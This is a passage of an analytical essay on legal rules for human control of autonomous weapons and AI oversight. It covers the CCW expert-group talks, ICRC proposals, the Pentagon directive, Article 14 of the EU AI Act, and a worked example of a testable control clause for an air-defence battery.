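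Wood would allow some attacks at level 5 if people limit where and for how long the weapon searches. Amoroso and Tamburrini think such limits are enough only when they are so tight that each targeting decision can still be traced to a person. Their borderline case is Brimstone, a British missile that can search for targets inside an area its operator has marked out. Because the missile can't loiter, the operator has to believe there are targets in the area, but the missile picks which one to hit. An earlier version could work only this way. It did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

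The default matters most for weapons that nobody foresaw. In 2021 the ICRC proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those that are unpredictable by design, and allowing the rest within limits. A new weapon outside the two bans would be lawful if it kept to the limits. Under Amoroso and Tamburrini's rule, it would have to work at level 1 or 2 until states agreed on an exception. If exceptions required consensus, one state could block an exception for a rival's air defences. Countries that rely on such defences would probably want their exceptions in the treaty before signing.

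The levels also leave out how well the person does the job. An officer who approves a strike after 20 seconds and one who studies the evidence for an hour are both at level 3. Amoroso and Tamburrini therefore add duties on design and training. Operators must get information they can understand and an explanation of why the machine suggests a target, and they must learn where the machine tends to fail.

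### Whom the duty binds

The law of war places duties on states and people, not machines. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* records this as a possible point of agreement in the UN talks, along with a duty on states to ensure that an operator or commander exercises judgement over the circumstances of use.

If a rule places the duty on the operator, investigators can easily check whether she complied, because they know who was at the screen. But she can't change the software or how much time it gives her. The designer can change both, but may not know where the army will use the weapon. The state decides whether to buy the weapon, where to use it and how many officers to train, but it usually judges its own compliance.

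In the case of the patrol drone that killed the farmer, rules should have required the designer to give the army separate error rates for daylight and dusk. They should have required the ministry to set limits on the drone's use based on those rates, and the commander to follow those limits.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's outline for a treaty has a similar structure, with separate parts on use, training and design. It would also require states to tell each other which exceptions they want and why.

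### Forbid the weapon or limit its use

A ban works best when an inspector can recognise what it forbids. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC proposes a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. An inspector could apply this ban by examining the target description the weapon uses. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians, or wounded and surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would get hold of them.

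The draft the expert group discussed in summer 2026 had a broader ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. The ban covers dangers that nobody has listed, but it is harder to apply because an inspector needs evidence of what the weapon does in many surroundings.

Limits suit weapons that are dangerous only in some circumstances. The ICRC wants states to use autonomous weapons only against *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank is always a military object, but a civilian bus is a lawful target only while it carries troops. A weapon searching for that bus may not detect that it has gone back to carrying schoolchildren. Earlier drafts contained this limit, but the summer draft did not.

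Whether a ban or a limit is better depends on what people can still check after launch. Limits on area, time and targets may be enough for an anti-tank weapon that searches a desert for ten minutes. But limiting the search area of a weapon that targets people in a city won't enable it to recognize who has just surrendered.

### Control, judgment, oversight and command

The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, first issued in 2012, which requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise that judgment. A rule that requires both judgment and control is stricter than one that requires only one of them, because a person can have either without the other. A commander can use judgment when she plans an attack and have no way to stop it afterwards, while an operator with a stop button and a blank screen has some control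 but no information on which to base a judgment.

Besides its best-known phrase, the 2012 directive included a specific rule that let human-supervised weapons defend bases and vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as the weapons did not select people as targets. But senior officials could override that policy, as Amoroso and Tamburrini point out, so a weapon that fails a US review today might pass one later.

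When the Pentagon revised the directive in 2023, it changed "a human operator" to "an operator" in the part of the autonomous weapon definition that refers to further intervention, which probably changes little. In 2026, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues still cited the 2023 version as the source of the most widely used definition. The United States can revise the directive again without any other country's agreement.

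EU law uses the word "oversight", which roughly means supervisory control. The word suits a caseworker who reviews software's decisions, but requiring oversight guarantees little with a weapon that finishes its attack before anyone can react.

"Command" moves the human role further from the action. Devitt proposed it in 2023 because it keeps people responsible without requiring constant direct control. Hepworth and colleagues develop the idea in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*. They think "meaningful human control" assumes fairly simple machines and a person who micromanages them. In Australian military doctrine, command includes responsibility, authority, accountability, decision-making and leadership, while control is a narrower authority over how others carry out orders.

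Their model is *mission command*, in which a commander explains what she wants to achieve and how much risk she accepts, and her subordinates decide how to do it. Many Western armies already claim to work this way. Mission command depends on mutual trust, a shared understanding of the problem and disciplined initiative from subordinates. Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines meet several of its principles only in some contexts.

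A lieutenant ordered to hold a bridge knows that she shouldn't shell the hospital beside it, but a commander can't assume that a machine has understood this, so she has to test the machine or write the limit down. "Command" describes well who should answer for the result, but a rule that used only this word could permit a weapon that nobody can recall.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who receives benefits. It doesn't cover systems that armies use only for military purposes. Article 14 has five paragraphs:

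1. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Read literally, this keeps a high-risk system off the market if nobody can oversee it effectively.
2. Oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in normal use and in misuse that someone could reasonably foresee.
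3. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its context. The provider can build them in, or specify measures for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system.
4. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. She must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system safely.
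5. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the requirement disproportionate.

Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. That July, the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the EU had postponed the high-risk duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, including hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products with their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys.

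Article 14 would give the caseworker at the welfare office the means to understand the software, reverse its decisions and stop it. But it doesn't set a minimum time for each claim or a share of errors she must catch. Her office could provide everything in paragraph 4 and still send her 20 claims an hour when she can check 15. A regulator could reply that nobody can oversee the software effectively at that pace, but would first have to establish what "effectively" means. The clause on automation bias is weak too, because the research Heller cites suggests that being aware of a bias doesn't reliably reduce it.

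In *Human Control over Automation*, Koulu (2020) criticised the EU's reliance on human oversight before the Act existed. She examined three policy documents and found that they revived an old division of labour between people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts had listed people as better at judgement and improvisation, and machines as better at speed and calculation. Decades of later research showed that people are poor at monitoring automation, but Koulu found little sign of this research in the documents. They did not discuss whether overseers could do the job, when they should intervene or what expertise they needed.

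Koulu also noticed that the documents described AI as a force that threatened human autonomy but said little about the companies that built it or the organisations that chose to use it. She suspects that human oversight is popular partly because it makes automated decisions seem legitimate, whether or not the overseer can catch mistakes. Oversight is also fairly easy to enact, because lawmakers can create a right to it and engineers can build a button for it without first settling who benefits from the system.

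The Act addresses part of this criticism, because it puts duties on providers and deployers and requires competent overseers. It doesn't address her deeper objection that people find it harder to question whether oversight works once it becomes a legal concept. Lawyers will argue about whether a company has complied with Article 14, and a company can comply without showing that its overseers reduce the number of wrong decisions. Green's proposal that agencies produce such evidence before they use an algorithm would close much of this gap.

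### The weapons talks since 2014

States first discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) at an informal meeting in 2014, and set up a formal expert group two years later. In 2018 Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed negotiating a treaty to ensure meaningful human control. The following year, states endorsed guiding principles, including one that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use lethal force, but they still did not agree on what control had to involve.

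In 2023 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to draft elements of an "instrument" without deciding whether it would be binding. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2024 draft prohibited weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes how the chair moved this clause from a part about existing law to a part about duties specific to autonomous weapons, which made it look more like a new obligation.

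The UN disarmament office's meeting page (UNODA, 2026) lists a 7 July draft report, a 3 September revision and the final report. The group adopted the final report by consensus on 4 September, after the chair stopped the clock to gain time. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text affirms the need for human control and judgment but omits the July draft's references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The text also no longer mentions ethical considerations or the design and development of weapons. Human Rights Watch says that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on weakening provisions that had wide support.

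The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial automatic transcript of a later meeting, records how states received the report. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, but called the result a solid basis for negotiating a treaty. The chair called it "monumental" and said every delegation had made difficult concessions.

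Even the agreed words mean different things to different states. Just before the report's adoption, according to another automatic United Nations transcript, Türkiye put on record that "control and human judgment" sets no legal standard beyond the existing law of war and doesn't require constant direct control. At the same meeting, the chair explained that whether the text covers a weapon depends on what the weapon can do, whatever its designers intended. The text covers a weapon that can choose what to attack within a whole class of targets, such as tanks, as distinct from one used against a particular formation that the attackers have identified.

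Russia told the later meeting that existing law applies fully to these weapons and that it saw no convincing case for further restrictions. It argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war and that states should choose their own forms of human control. The United States, Russia and Israel signalled opposition to binding rules, according to WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*, and the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines.

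Austria argued that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way. Supporters of new rules also want to close gaps in accountability, ThePrint reports. Russia is right that an indiscriminate attack is already illegal, whatever weapon is used. But this doesn't resolve Austria's concern, because two armies could both accept that law and still disagree about whether a given weapon has enough human control to comply with it.

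Before the Review Conference in November 2026, campaigners asked for a treaty to be ready after one year of negotiations. The conference instead extended the expert group's work through 2028, when the group is due to recommend a legal form. Anews reports that more than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty at the conference, and that in a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 had backed a call for negotiations. But the CCW works by consensus, so a few states can block what most want.

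Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as they did over landmines, though the states with the most advanced weapons might then stay out. But the United States never joined the landmine treaty and still, over time, stopped deploying mines and reduced its stockpiles, according to WGCU. A country can therefore reject a treaty and still show restraint, though it's unclear from one example how much of that restraint the treaty caused.

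### Whether anyone can check such a rule

Some of the four missing conditions are easier to replace than others. Some *predictability* is already implied, because attackers must limit a weapon's effects and can't do so without predicting them. The chair also said the report's measures are based on a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances.

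*Reliability* is different from predictability. An army may predict quite accurately that a weapon will hit a civilian vehicle in one attack out of 50. The weapon would then meet a demand for predictability, though perhaps nobody should use it. The July draft would have required a weapon's targeting to be "adequately predictable and reliable". This wording doesn't set a figure, but it would oblige an army to produce one.

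Testers can partly do without *explainability*, since they can compare pairs of cases to learn what a system responds to, even if nobody can follow its calculations. The officer at the screen has no time for such tests. If the software labels an aircraft hostile, she needs to know whether it did so because of the aircraft's speed or because of a missing reply to a radio query.

*Traceability* is the condition an investigator would need most. Suppose an army says an officer judged a strike carefully. Without a record of what the sensors detected, what she saw and when she acted, nobody can confirm or refute the army's claim.

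An inspector could still use the September text against a weapon that no person limits or supervises. For the many weapons with some human involvement, she would have to rely on whatever evidence the army had chosen to keep. States could restore the missing conditions before 2028, or write them into their own military rules without waiting for anyone else.

### Two clauses for one battery

Suppose an army stations an air-defence battery near a city with an airport. Its radar detects objects 40 kilometres away and takes 5 seconds to classify them, and the battery must launch at least 20 seconds before an object arrives. An airliner flying towards it at 250 metres a second would take 160 seconds to arrive, so an officer has 135 seconds to decide whether to fire. She has 25 seconds for a rocket travelling at 800 metres a second. If ten rockets come at once, she has an average of 2.5 seconds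 for each.

A vague clause for this battery might read:

> The state shall ensure context-appropriate human control and judgment over the battery.

A testable one might read:

> 1. The battery may launch at an object slower than 450 metres a second only if an officer approves. She must have at least 60 seconds for each decision, and her screen must show civilian flight routes and any reply to the identification query.
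> 2. The battery may launch automatically at faster objects during an attack warning, for up to four hours at a time, if an officer can cancel the launch. The army must keep its own aircraft below 450 metres a second or out of the area.
> 3. Before deployment and after every software change, crews must handle 3,000 simulated approaches by civilian aircraft at operational pace without approving a launch.
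> 4. The army must keep records of what the sensors detected, what the officer saw and when she acted.

At 450 metres a second, the officer has about 64 seconds, so the first limit is feasible. The third is demanding but practical, since 3,000 one-minute approaches take 50 hours. A crew that wrongly approves one launch in 1,000 would have about a 5 percent chance of passing.

Now suppose the battery shoots down an airliner. The software displayed its alert late, and the officer had 12 seconds to decide.

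| Question | Vague clause | Testable clause |
|---|---|---|
| Did the army break the rule? | It can argue that an officer approved the launch and that the context left little time | Yes, because she had 12 seconds instead of 60 |
| Who has to answer? | Probably the officer | Whoever deployed a battery that gave her too little time |
| Could anyone have found the fault earlier? | Perhaps, but no one had to look | Probably, in the tests at operational pace |
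| What if there are no records? | The army may have had no duty to keep them | The army has broken the rule |

If the records showed instead that she had 135 seconds and approved the launch after five, without looking at the flight routes, she would bear much more responsibility.

The testable clause would make it harder for the army to defend the city against a large missile attack. Cruise missiles can fly as slowly as airliners. If 20 of them approach together at 250 metres a second, each officer has time to judge only two, so the army would need ten officers on duty. The army might ask for an exception that allows automatic launches once the airport has closed and civilian aircraft have left the area. The vague clause would let it switch to automatic mode without asking. That could save the city during an attack, but it could also destroy an airliner that was late to leave.

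A treaty could let each state set its own figures for each weapon, but require it to disclose them to the other parties and run the tests in front of inspectors. Türkiye told the expert group that the report must not oblige states to share source code or training data. These tests would require neither, because an inspector can watch a crew handle simulated aircraft without seeing how the software works. A state could still give its officers only five seconds, but it would have to justify that limit to the other parties.
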